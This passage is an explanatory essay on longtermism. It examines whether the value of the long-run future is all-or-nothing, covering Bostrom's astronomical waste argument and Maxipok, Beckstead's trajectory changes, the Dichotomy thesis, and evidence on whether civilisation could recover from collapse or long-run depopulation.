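# Is the value of the long-run future all-or-nothing? Recovery from disaster, mediocre futures and the case for improving quality

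## How the future came to be seen as saved or lost

Longtermism is the ethical view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter a great deal. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) starts from the strong form of this view, which holds that nothing about today's most important decisions matters more than their effect on the long-term future. Since the early 2000s, a common answer to what longtermists should aim for has been to reduce the chance that humanity dies out or suffers some other disaster it can never undo.

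That answer assumes that possible futures fall sharply into two groups. Either humanity survives and flourishes, or a catastrophe ruins its prospects. *Against Maxipok* describes the view this way. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that has produced much of the recent work against the view. If the view is right, the way to help the far future is to shift probability from the bad group to the good one. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that it is probably wrong, because a civilisation could avoid the obvious catastrophes, grow very rich, give people most of what they want for themselves, and still fall far short of the good it might have achieved.

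### Why a long future dominates the sum

The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. Suppose a rescue service can send out only one boat. On the northern route, the crew will certainly save 100 people. On the southern route, they have a 10% chance of saving 2,000 and will otherwise save nobody. The expected number of people saved is 100 in the north and 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 in the south. Someone who goes by expected value sends the boat south, despite the 90% chance of saving nobody. Many people balk at this, and more so as the probabilities get smaller and the possible gains larger, but most arguments about the far future rely on this kind of reasoning.

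The same example works with the whole human future in place of the boat. If ten billion people live in each century and humanity lasts another million years, about 100 trillion people are still to come. Lowering the chance of extinction this century from 5.0% to 4.9% then adds 100 billion lives in expectation, more than ten times the number of people alive today. This estimate is too high because it ignores every later chance of extinction, but even a tenth of it would exceed the present population. It also rests on the moral judgements that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it and that it is good for additional people with good lives to exist.

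Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit expected most people to say that the larger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, where almost all the deaths occur. He thought the difference between killing 99% and killing 100% was very much greater.

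Parfit's reason was how long civilisation might last. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so history so far may be a tiny fraction of all civilised history. A war that killed 99% of people would be a horror within that history, but one that killed everyone would end it. Parfit thought people with quite different values should agree. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total of wellbeing, would count the lost happiness. People who care more about science, art or the slow progress towards a just world would count the lost achievements.

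This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the survivors of the war that kills 99%, who would number about 80 million at today's population, would rebuild. If they gradually died out, or lived on indefinitely as scattered farmers, the war would destroy most of the future value that extinction would destroy, and the gap Parfit pointed to would shrink. Whether survivors would recover is largely an empirical question that his thought experiment cannot settle.

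### Astronomical waste

Parfit had in mind a billion years on one planet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, also considered other stars. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10¹³ stars. His cautious estimate assumed that ten billion people could live around an average star. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. His other estimate allowed for minds that run on computers. He assumed that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, which gave a loss of roughly 10²⁹ lives a second. His argument relied only on these numbers being huge, not on their exact values.

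Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians should make reducing extinction risk "priority number one, two, three and four", even though this argument seems to favour developing technology and settling space as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. A ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, while extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth about 1% of that future, or ten million years, which is how Bostrom could claim that such a reduction would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

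(The title phrase has since drifted. As the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry observes, writers now often use it for the cost of an expansion into space that fails or goes wrong, where Bostrom meant the cost of a late one. The EA Forum is a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, in which many of these arguments grew up.)

According to Bostrom, much of this holds outside utilitarianism. It is enough that a moral view adds up value across people, without counting each person for less because there are many others, and does not discount the future for being far off. The conclusion still holds if a good life also includes relationships, character and beauty, or if only a significant part of what matters adds up in this way. He thought it also holds with some degree of discounting.

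The main exception is person-affecting views, which hold that our obligations are to people who exist or will exist, and that nobody is wronged or deprived when a possible person never comes into being. If nobody now alive will live long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, extinction is bad on these views because it takes an average of perhaps 40 years from each living person. Bostrom placed that loss in the same broad range as world poverty and disease, which makes it very important but not enough to outweigh everything else. If some living people might live that long, perhaps through medical advances that halt ageing, the stakes for them become enormous, but so does the reason to hurry, since a safe future that arrives after their deaths does nothing for them. The case for putting safety before speed is therefore strongest for people who think the absence of future lives is itself a loss.

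### Existential catastrophe and Maxipok

A year earlier, in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) had named what safety should guard against. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) reworded this as a threat of premature extinction, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. Because the extinction must be premature, a civilisation that has done a good part of what it could, and ends because the usable energy in its part of the universe has run out, has not suffered an existential catastrophe.

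Extinction is the plainest case, but the definition also covers disasters that humanity survives. Bostrom imagined a religious or ecological movement that comes to rule the world, uses surveillance or mind control to make its government proof against rebellion, and permanently stops technological progress. He also imagined a war that destroys industrial society, which the survivors never rebuild because their ancestors have already used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. Both are existential catastrophes because humanity loses almost all of its potential, even though the species continues.

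Such cases differ from ordinary disasters, however large, because they are permanent. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade would be extremely horrible, but he classed it among the risks that humanity can endure because recovery would remain possible. The classification does not measure how much people would suffer under such an empire.

The idea was one stage in a longer widening of concern. *Beyond Existential Risk* traces this from late twentieth-century fears of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, to human extinction from any cause, and then through Bostrom to every permanent and drastic loss of potential. The paper also raises the question of why the widening should stop there. Once a catastrophe can be a future that is much poorer than it might have been, the definition depends heavily on what counts as "drastic". Losing 99%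 of humanity's potential surely qualifies, but it is unclear whether losing a third does, even though that would be an immense loss by any ordinary standard.

Bostrom turned the concept into practical advice with a rule he called Maxipok: make an "okay outcome" as likely as possible, meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. He meant it for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole, and as at best a rule of thumb, because preventing terminal disaster is not the only moral aim. In 2002 he gave it as his subjective opinion that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%.

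Maxipok is a kind of satisficing rule that aims for an okay future and does not distinguish among futures that meet that bar. A civilisation that avoids catastrophe and then squanders most of its opportunities counts as okay, and so does one that does nearly as well as any civilisation could. Improving the first until it matches the second counts for nothing under the rule. As a guide to the long-run good, this is harmless only if there is little to gain above the bar, or if nobody can do anything to gain it. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name Dichotomy for the first possibility, the all-or-nothing picture in which futures cluster near zero value or near one very high value, whatever we do.

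### A scale for the value of futures

Testing that picture requires a way to measure how good a future is. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale on which near-term extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future, the one humanity would get if things went exceptionally well, has a value of 1. They define "exceptionally well" as the 99.99th percentile of the ways the future might go, weighted by likelihood, which leaves only a one in ten thousand chance of a better future. This is a demanding standard, but a more grounded one than the best future anyone could describe.

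Values between 0 (extinction) and 1 (the best feasible future) are defined using gambles. To find the value of a future F, we compare getting F for certain with a lottery that brings the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. If F is better than extinction but worse than the best feasible future, the lottery is better when *p* is close enough to 1, and F is better when *p* is close enough to 0. At some *p* in between, the two are equally good. That *p* is the value of F, because the expected value of the lottery is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 chance of the best feasible future or extinction. Futures worse than extinction, such as a world dominated by suffering, have values below 0.

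Moral views differ over which option in each comparison is morally better, so two people may agree on every fact about a future and still give it different numbers. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable moral views do not yield numbers at all, but they think a wide variety do, including some on which things other than consequences also matter.

On this scale, they call a future near-best, or a eutopia, if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and mostly-great if it has at least 50%. A surviving future that is worth having but falls well short of mostly-great can fairly be called mediocre.

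| Value | Kind of future |
|---|---|
| 1 | Best feasible |
| 0.9 or more | Near-best |
| 0.5 or more | Mostly-great |
| Above 0 but well below 0.5 | Mediocre |
| 0 | Near-term extinction |
| Below 0 | Worse than extinction |

The thresholds are only labels. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as one from 0.45 to 0.55, even though only the second crosses a threshold. A world at 0.1 could be wonderful for the people in it and far better than the present one, but it would be only a tenth as good as the best feasible future. A 20% chance of that best future, with extinction otherwise, would therefore be better than the world at 0.1 for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that verdicts like this are not intuitively obvious, and many people will take them as a reason to think that the number for such a world should be much higher.

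The expected value of the future also depends on how well things go if humanity survives. Suppose the chance of near-term extinction is 20%. If every future in which humanity survives is worth 1 on this scale, the expected value is 0.8, and extinction accounts for the whole shortfall of 0.2. If each of those futures is worth only 0.2, the expected value is 0.16. Extinction still accounts for 0.2 of the shortfall, but another 0.64 comes from futures in which humanity survives and does far less well than it could. The example leaves open how much probability lies between the two ends of the scale and whether we can shift it.

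## What the all-or-nothing assumption says, and what follows from it

Bostrom's argument for making the reduction of existential risk the top priority settles neither of those points. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead accepted that the far future matters most, but doubted that reducing existential risk was clearly the best way to improve it.

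### The 2013 exchange

Beckstead wrote out Bostrom's reasoning as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Humanity's influence on the future is, in expectation, astronomically large.
2. If it is that large, the future has astronomically large expected value.
3. If the future is worth that much, what matters most is making the most of humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some of the things we can do would reduce existential risk by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
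5. If long-term potential matters most, and we can reduce existential risk by such an amount, then the best thing to do depends mainly on effects on existential risk.
6. So the best thing to do depends mainly on effects on existential risk.

He objected to the fifth premise. The earlier premises establish that the future is enormously valuable and that we can help protect it, but they don't cover what else might change its value. Bostrom counted a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk as worth about 1% of the whole future. By the same reasoning, a reform that made every later century 1% better would be worth nearly as much, since both gains are multiplied by the same huge number.

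Beckstead granted that preventing extinction would be better than improving social norms in a way that made the future one millionth better. But the size of a problem is weak evidence about where effort does the most good, which also depends on how much work is already going into each problem, what additional work would achieve, and whether some part of the smaller problem is unusually easy to solve. Bostrom had given reasons for ranking existential risk above faster development and ordinary near-term benefits, but Beckstead found no comparable argument for ranking it above every other lasting change.

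He called such changes trajectory changes. The world's trajectory, in his sense, is a rough summary of how the future will unfold: how rich and happy people are, what technology they have, how far science and culture have developed, and how well things are going overall. He suggested picturing it as a set of graphs with time along the bottom. Saving a child's life may speed up a country's growth very slightly, so that later points on the graphs arrive a little sooner. A trajectory change alters the course of the lines. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so Edison mainly brought a date forward. The United States Constitution could easily have been a different document, and because it is hard to amend, its particular wording still shapes policy more than two centuries on. (Two centuries is still very short by Bostrom's standards, and whether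 anything of this kind could last for millions of years is a separate question.)

Beckstead proposed to keep the first three premises and replace the rest:

- 4′. Some of the things we can do would change the world's trajectory by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
- 5′. If long-term potential matters most, and we can change the trajectory by such an amount, then the best thing to do depends mainly on effects on the trajectory.
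- 6′. So the best thing to do depends mainly on effects on the trajectory.

Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme case of what Beckstead calls a trajectory change, so anyone who accepts the original fourth premise must also accept the new one. He called the revised argument strictly more plausible, though less focused.

The revision also makes the argument relevant to more people. In a later essay, Beckstead pointed out that a trajectory change can alter how good people's lives are without altering how many people ever live, which matters to many people who see no loss in a possible person's never being born. He used a case of Parfit's in which a community chooses to use up its resources, making life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many more. The choice also changes who meets whom and when children are conceived, so the people who live in the poorer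 centuries would never have existed had the community conserved. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to name anyone the choice harmed, yet almost everyone still thinks the community had a reason to conserve. Beckstead added a principle of scale, which says that improving the quality of life for N future people is N times as important as improving it for one. With the usual assumptions about the size of the future, this makes some trajectory changes overwhelmingly important even for someone who gives no weight to preventing extinction. He admitted that philosophers would dispute the principle and that he had no argument that it still holds at very large numbers.

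Bostrom read the 2013 essay in draft and replied by e-mail. He argued that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be correct but less useful. Taken to the extreme, it becomes "do what is best", which is certainly true but gives no guidance. He also argued that the concept of existential risk already includes many trajectory changes, not only extinction.

Bostrom then said that the concept is more useful to the extent that likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good ones and very bad ones. If many roughly equally plausible futures differ by degree, it is less useful and people would have to "resort to a more complicated calculation". He thought the first description was closer to the truth, partly because extinction is so clear-cut and partly because many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. But he allowed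 that some things, such as the values people hold around the world and how well they coordinate, might vary more or less continuously, and that their effect on the long-run outcome might too.

The two men therefore agreed about what the dispute depended on, but differed over what to do in the meantime. Beckstead held that the astronomical waste argument cannot by itself show that reducing existential risk matters more than making other lasting improvements, unless we are highly confident that surviving civilisations end up close to the best outcome. That seems right as a point about the argument, but someone who compared actual projects might still find that the best ones reduce existential risk, as Beckstead acknowledged.

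### Dichotomy and the two kinds of impact

Bostrom's condition was loose enough that people could agree with it and mean different things. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi made it precise. They define Dichotomy as the claim that, across possible futures, the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe has a distribution that is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". This means the distribution has two peaks, one for near-worthless futures and one for very good ones. The definition covers only the difference we make, so it excludes value that exists whatever we do, such as that of distant alien civilisations.

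The definition of Dichotomy covers both where the probability lies today and what anyone can do to change it. Even if every likely future is now at one end or the other, Dichotomy is false if some available action could bring about a future in the middle.

MacAskill and Assadi also restate Maxipok as a claim that can be true or false, namely that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. They suggest, as an illustration, that "near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%. If the claim is true, someone who looks only at existential risk will not overlook a project that does very well in some other way.

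Testing it requires a way to separate the two routes. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, and let catastrophe count as 0. The expected value of the future is then P × K. Write x for the action under consideration and b for a baseline in which the person simply wastes the time or money. The gain from the action is PxKx − PbKb, which is the same as

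(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term is the action's existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

The paper's main example is a choice about world government. Terrorists have gained access to biological weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that they will do so this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the value of the future without the government, given that humanity survives, is set at 1, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95.

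| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | (1 − 0.99) × 1 | +0.01 |
| Trajectory impact | 1 × (0.95 − 1) | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.95 − 0.99 | −0.04 |

Forethought points out that maxipok favours the government because it removes the risk, even though the government leaves the future worse in expectation.

This conclusion depends on the numbers. With the same 5% loss, the government would be worth having if it removed a risk above 5%, or if the 1% risk came back every century and the government removed it each time. In the second case, the chance of surviving six centuries without the government is 0.99⁶, or about 94%, which is less than the 95% of value that the government preserves. People who think a dangerous technology stays dangerous may therefore accept the method and reach the opposite conclusion. The example still shows that a permanent 5% loss can outweigh a reduction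 in extinction risk. Under Maxipok the loss would not count, because 5% is not drastic.

The split between the two terms depends partly on convention when an action changes both P and K by a lot, although the total does not. An action that raised each of them from 0.5 to 1 would add 0.75 in all, which the formula divides into 0.25 of existential impact and 0.5 of trajectory impact. If the formula valued the change in risk at Kx rather than Kb, the two figures would swap. In the world-government case, using Kx would move only 0.0005 from one term to the other, so the choice does not matter there.

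### From Dichotomy to Maxipok

If Dichotomy is true, K is about the same whatever we do, because every future that avoids catastrophe has roughly the same high value. The trajectory term is then close to zero, so ranking actions by overall impact gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their effect on risk.

The inference needs two further assumptions, which MacAskill and Assadi call fairly innocuous and do not dispute. The first is that we can meaningfully change the total probability of landing in the catastrophe cluster. If we could not, the existential term would also be close to zero, and small remaining differences in trajectory might determine which action was best. The second is that moving a future within a cluster changes its value much less than moving it from the low cluster to the high one.

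The assumption about differences within a cluster is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose the high cluster runs from 0.9 to 1, and humanity has an 80% chance of reaching it. Most people would call that distribution all-or-nothing. But an action that moved the surviving future from 0.9 to 1 would add 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to expected value, as much as cutting the risk of catastrophe by almost nine percentage points. Few people would expect any single project to do either, so the case for Maxipok depends on how the achievable gains within the cluster compare with the achievable changes in risk. A defender of Maxipok therefore needs reason to think either that the high cluster is very narrow or that nobody can affect where in it the future will land.

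### What an all-or-nothing distribution looks like

A "strongly bimodal" distribution can be more or less extreme, and beta distributions can illustrate the differences. A beta distribution spreads probability over the range from 0 to 1, and two parameters set its shape. When the parameters are equal, the average is 0.5. At (1, 1), every value is equally likely. As both parameters fall below 1, probability moves from the middle to the two ends. The last column of the table shows the average value of futures that avoid catastrophe, defined as a value below 0.1. Percentages are rounded.

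| Parameters | Below 0.1 | From 0.1 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 | Average value if catastrophe is avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.55 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 20% | 59% | 20% | 0.62 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 41% | 19% | 41% | 0.84 |

All three distributions give the future an expected value of 0.5, but they differ greatly in how much there is to gain from safety. Suppose we could rule out every catastrophe without changing the relative chances of the other futures. This would raise the expected value to only 0.55 on the flat distribution, but to 0.84 on the most sharply divided one.

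The middle row shows that the shape of a graph can be misleading. The (0.5, 0.5) distribution has the U shape that people have in mind when they call the future all-or-nothing, but more than half of its probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9. That share is still almost a fifth at (0.1, 0.1), and it falls to about 2% only when the parameters are (0.01, 0.01).

These curves are only illustrations, and nobody has the data to estimate the real one. The gradual view doesn't require an average of 0.5 or a symmetrical spread, since likely futures could differ by degree and still lie mostly in the lower half of the range.

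### When value spans many orders of magnitude

One common reason for expecting a binary future is that possible futures differ so much in size. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the number of star systems within reach at roughly 10²². If value is proportional to the number of systems a flourishing civilisation settles, a civilisation that settled 10¹⁶ of them would achieve only a millionth of the possible value. On a linear scale, that is indistinguishable from zero, as is the value of a civilisation that never leaves Earth. So if someone gives most of their probability to futures that stop well short of the limit, and most of the rest to futures that nearly reach it, a graph of their beliefs will show one spike near zero, another near the maximum, and very little in between.

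But a wide range of possible sizes does not produce the high-value cluster that Dichotomy requires. Suppose someone has no idea how far settlement will go, and thinks each tenfold step from one system to 10²² equally likely. On the linear scale, they would give about 95% probability to futures below 0.1, about 4% to futures between 0.1 and 0.9, and only 0.2% to anything better. This distribution has a single cluster, near zero, with a long thin tail above it.

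The tail also matters more than its 4% probability suggests. Under this distribution, a future with a value close to 0.8 is half as likely as one equally close to 0.4 but twice as valuable, so the two contribute equally to the expected value. The same is true all along the scale, so futures between 0.1 and 0.9 supply 80% of the expected value. Someone with these beliefs should care a great deal about whether a large civilisation ends up at 0.3 or 0.6.

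A second cluster needs its own explanation. For example, civilisations that begin to spread might almost always continue until they reach the physical limit, and might also use the resources they reach almost as well as possible. The case for a binary future then depends on those claims about behaviour and on the moral assumption that value keeps rising in proportion to resources. If doubling the size of an already enormous civilisation falls far short of doubling its value, futures that looked negligible on the linear scale are worth a larger share of the best outcome's value, and the gap between the clusters begins to fill.

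### A cluster below zero

All the distributions so far stop at zero, but some possible futures are worse than extinction. If such futures have substantial probability, the distribution has a third cluster below zero, and Dichotomy as MacAskill and Assadi define it is false, even if no futures fall between 0 and 1.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a future worth 1, a 40% chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 10% chance of a future full of suffering, worth −1. The expected value is 0.4. One project would shift five percentage points of probability from extinction to the good future. Another would shift five points from the suffering future to extinction. Each adds 0.05 to the expected value. Under maxipok, only the first project counts, because extinction and vast suffering both fail to be okay outcomes. The formula for existential and trajectory impact also leaves out the second project's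 benefit, because it sets the value of every catastrophe at 0. To include it, we would need a further term for changes in how bad the catastrophes are.

A negative cluster also changes what survival is worth. If an averted extinction leads to the good future or the suffering one in the same five-to-one proportion as before, the average value of surviving is 0.67 rather than 1. If the suffering future is worth −10 rather than −1, the average is about −0.83, and preventing extinction does harm in expectation unless the survivors can avoid that future. Moral views differ widely on how bad such a future would be, so this result depends heavily on which view one holds. In his 2013 reply, Bostrom called it "obviously important" to make futures of negative value less likely, and listed this among the considerations that the simple concept of existential risk does not capture.

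### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

After the 2026 paper came out, one reader objected online that it had picked the wrong target. Maxipok, as Bostrom presented it, is a heuristic, so it can't be true or false, only more or less reliable than the other rules the same people might have followed. On this reading, the paper refutes the much stronger claim that Maxipok applies so widely that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good, impartially considered, should make it their guiding principle. Because that claim is so strong, the paper also has to attribute to its defenders a very strong form of Dichotomy, which the reader doubted that Bostrom ever held.

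The objection has some force. The world-government case shows that Maxipok can give the wrong answer, but so can every rule of thumb, and a heuristic is worth giving up only if a replacement works better in practice. Another reader pointed out that Maxipok has the practical advantage that rivals can agree on it. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world while disagreeing bitterly about any decision that would fix particular values in place. MacAskill and Assadi propose a replacement, to avoid harmful lock-ins and improve the ones that happen, but they do not show that people who tried to follow it would do more good than people who tried to follow Maxipok.

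Still, the paper openly replaces Bostrom's rule with a more exact claim, and that claim is worth testing. The reader who raised the objection agreed that Bostrom sometimes supported the strong version in his writing and that others have invoked it. Beckstead had met people in the effective altruism movement who gave Bostrom's argument as their main reason for thinking that the best charities focused on existential risk. Whether the strong version is true matters to anyone who reasons this way.

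The same reader proposed a weaker Dichotomy to support the heuristic. On this version, *most* lock-ins whose predictable long-term effects take us away from the best outcomes would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would have been without them. Those lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would cover them. The reader allowed for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its share well and one that does not.

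The paper's arguments only partly apply to this weaker version. A single case of a 5% loss cannot refute a claim about most cases. MacAskill and Assadi also observe that a permanent dictator could run the world anywhere from as badly as possible to as well as possible, but this doesn't show how often the result would fall in between. Their argument that different groups may divide up the resources of space comes closer to refuting the weaker claim, because it describes a general way for losses of every size to arise. If most lock-ins involve such a division, the weaker claim is false. But it may well be true if most lock-ins give everything to one set of values, and getting values slightly wrong wastes nearly all the potential of the resources. MacAskill and Assadi cannot rule that out, because they are agnostic about how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest.

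How much the weaker claim would help Maxipok depends on how large a majority "most" means. Suppose there are ten equally likely lock-ins, nine of which would each eliminate 95% of the future's value and one of which would eliminate 30%. The nine account for 97% of the expected loss, so focusing only on them would miss little unless the mild one were far easier to prevent. If six were drastic and four mild, the mild ones would account for about 17% of the expected loss, and they would be the better target if they were even modestly easier to prevent. This was Beckstead's original objection to inferring the value of work on a problem from the problem's size.

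Accepting the weaker claim would also bring the two sides closer in practice. Delaying irreversible decisions, or keeping power from falling into too few hands, would count as reducing existential risk, so a follower of Maxipok would have reason to do much of what MacAskill and Assadi recommend. One large difference would remain, because the weaker claim compares a world after a harmful lock-in with the world we would have had without it. If the world without it would be worth only 0.2 on the scale, most of the possible value would be missing even without a harmful lock-in, and the weaker claim gives no reason to think we could not gain some of it.

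## Could civilisation rebuild after a collapse?

Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors of a disaster rebuilding what they lost. The argument that they would has five steps: some people survive the disaster, they and their children avoid dying out over the following decades, the population recovers, people keep farming or take it up again, and industry eventually returns.

### Would the survivors die out?

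Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020) is one of the few detailed attempts at the first two steps. She defined collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, transport and effective government, failing at once for more than six months. She asked whether extinction would follow within about a generation, and left aside extinction caused by a second disaster or after centuries of stagnation. She worked through three cases.

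| Deaths | Initial survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None, as in a pandemic | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling, as in a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | A worse nuclear winter, plus biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

In the first case, Rodriguez doubted that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, the food in shops and storage would feed billions of people for only several months to a year. She expected violence and hunger to reduce the population, probably to hundreds of millions or fewer, until there were few enough people for the remaining supplies to last for years. During this "grace period", people who had never grown food could learn to. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she thought more than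 50 million of them would very likely survive with the skills and resources to keep farming.

History also offers some discouraging cases. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has described expeditions of fit, well-supplied European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. The Franklin expedition, over 100 men stranded in the Arctic, died because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook and found almost all the knowledge that such explorers had lacked. Reading about a technique doesn't make someone able to use it, but survivors would also have knives, lighters, plastic sheeting and several years of practice.

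A nuclear winter would make food much harder to grow. Models of a war between the United States and Russia put the cooling at 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5–10°C in the Southern. Rodriguez expected mass starvation, with farming still possible in places such as New Zealand, Australia and perhaps parts of South America and Central Africa. Her best guess was that the population would fall to between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly argued that New Zealand and south-eastern Australia are unlikely targets and would escape the worst of the cooling. He saw little reason why they would not survive with most of their technology.

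Radiation would kill many more people, but it wouldn't reach everyone. An older study found that a war using 10,000 megatons of weapons would spread lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Present arsenals have about a quarter of that explosive power, so simple scaling suggests lethal fallout over 7.5% of that land. Nuclear power stations might also melt down once their backup systems failed, but some places have few reactors. Australia, for example, has only one.

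All three cases depend on how few people are needed to start a new population. Rodriguez put the minimum at 100 to 1,000, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, summarised her view as saying that just one group of around 300 would need to survive. Everyone dies only if every group dies out. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that they all do is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45%, though Rodriguez did not believe that a group that large would be so likely to die out.

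This calculation treats each group's fate as independent of the others'. If there is a 5% chance of some condition that nobody could survive, the chance of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledged this problem, but replied that real disasters affect different regions very unevenly. She thought the chance of extinction would exceed 50% only once the number of initial survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

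She stressed that her work was a first pass. She spent five to ten hours on whether people could live without modern food, water and power, and one or two on whether fighting would prevent it. She called her estimates of leftover supplies very rough. But her conclusion for the milder cases could hold despite large errors, because even if only one in a thousand of the 800 million people in her second case lived on, 800,000 would remain.

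### Would their numbers grow back?

If a collapse left 1% of today's population, the population would have to grow a hundredfold to recover. That would take about 460 years at 1% annual growth and about 4,600 years at 0.1%, which is closer to the usual rate before industrialisation.

Ord pointed out that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century without ending European civilisation. The population recovered over the next few centuries. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill added the example of Hiroshima, whose population returned to its pre-bomb level within about a decade. Hiroshima is weak evidence about a global collapse, because the rest of Japan could send food, builders and new residents. The Black Death is a better comparison, but medieval Europeans had larger families than most people do now, so a population might recover more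 slowly today.

The economists Geruso and Spears argue in *With a Whimper* (2023; later a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025) that humanity may shrink to a vulnerable size without any disaster. They start from the fact that two-thirds of people live in countries where women have too few children on average to replace the current generation. Replacement takes slightly more than two children per woman, because slightly more boys than girls are born and a few children die young.

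Geruso and Spears used the United Nations' central projection to 2100, then assumed that every country's fertility rate moves over a few decades to 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. On this projection, annual births fall from about 140 million in 2022 to below 20 million by 2345 and below 10 million by 2445. Fewer than 30 billion people would ever be born after today, compared with about 120 billion so far. Other fertility rates below two lead to a similar decline, but on different dates.

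| Children per woman | Where this rate is now normal | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2280 |

They worried that a population of a few million or a few hundred million would be fragile, though they did not expect the decline to continue until the last couple had a single child. Fewer people means fewer specialists, so a small economy might not be able to make a new kind of vaccine. It also means fewer new ideas, which matter more than most goods because everyone can use the same idea at once. Some protections also cost the same however many people they protect. If deflecting an asteroid has a fixed price, a 0.1% tax on ten billion people raises twice as much towards it as a 50% tax on ten million equally rich people.

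The main dispute is whether fertility could stay low for centuries. Geruso and Spears found 27 countries with good records where the average number of children over a woman's lifetime has fallen below 1.9 for some group of women born since 1950. The average has not since risen above two in any of them. They also cited a forecast by the demographers Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300.

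Some people expect groups with large families, such as the Amish, to reverse the decline by outgrowing everyone else. Geruso and Spears replied that fertility has been falling in high-fertility groups too, and that many children leave the group they grow up in. They cited a simulation in which a small group needed around seven centuries of very high fertility to make a major difference to the world population.

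Karpf's *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb* objects that the two economists' later book dismisses the possibility that future generations will want different things. The chapter is more cautious and says that a reversal is possible, calling depopulation a risk, not a certainty. Still, the evidence covers a few decades of a trend that would have to last for several centuries. The 27 countries are also not independent tests, because they all went through similar changes in education, work and contraception at about the same time.

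It is also unclear how much of this evidence would apply after a collapse. Survivors who farmed by hand would have less contraception and more use for children's labour, so they would probably have larger families. But fertility has fallen below replacement in southern India, where incomes are modest and only a minority of women do paid work, and there is no accepted explanation for why it falls almost everywhere. Even if survivors did have large families, depopulation would matter to the recovery argument, because a disaster in 2400 might strike a much smaller population and leave fewer people to rebuild.

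### What happens to population after a shock

Another chapter in the same book is about whether the number of people would return to its old path after a disaster. In the working-paper version, *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) grant that the total number of good lives is what matters and that most of those lives lie in the far future. They then examine an assumption they call Recovery, that any change in population short of extinction has only a temporary effect.

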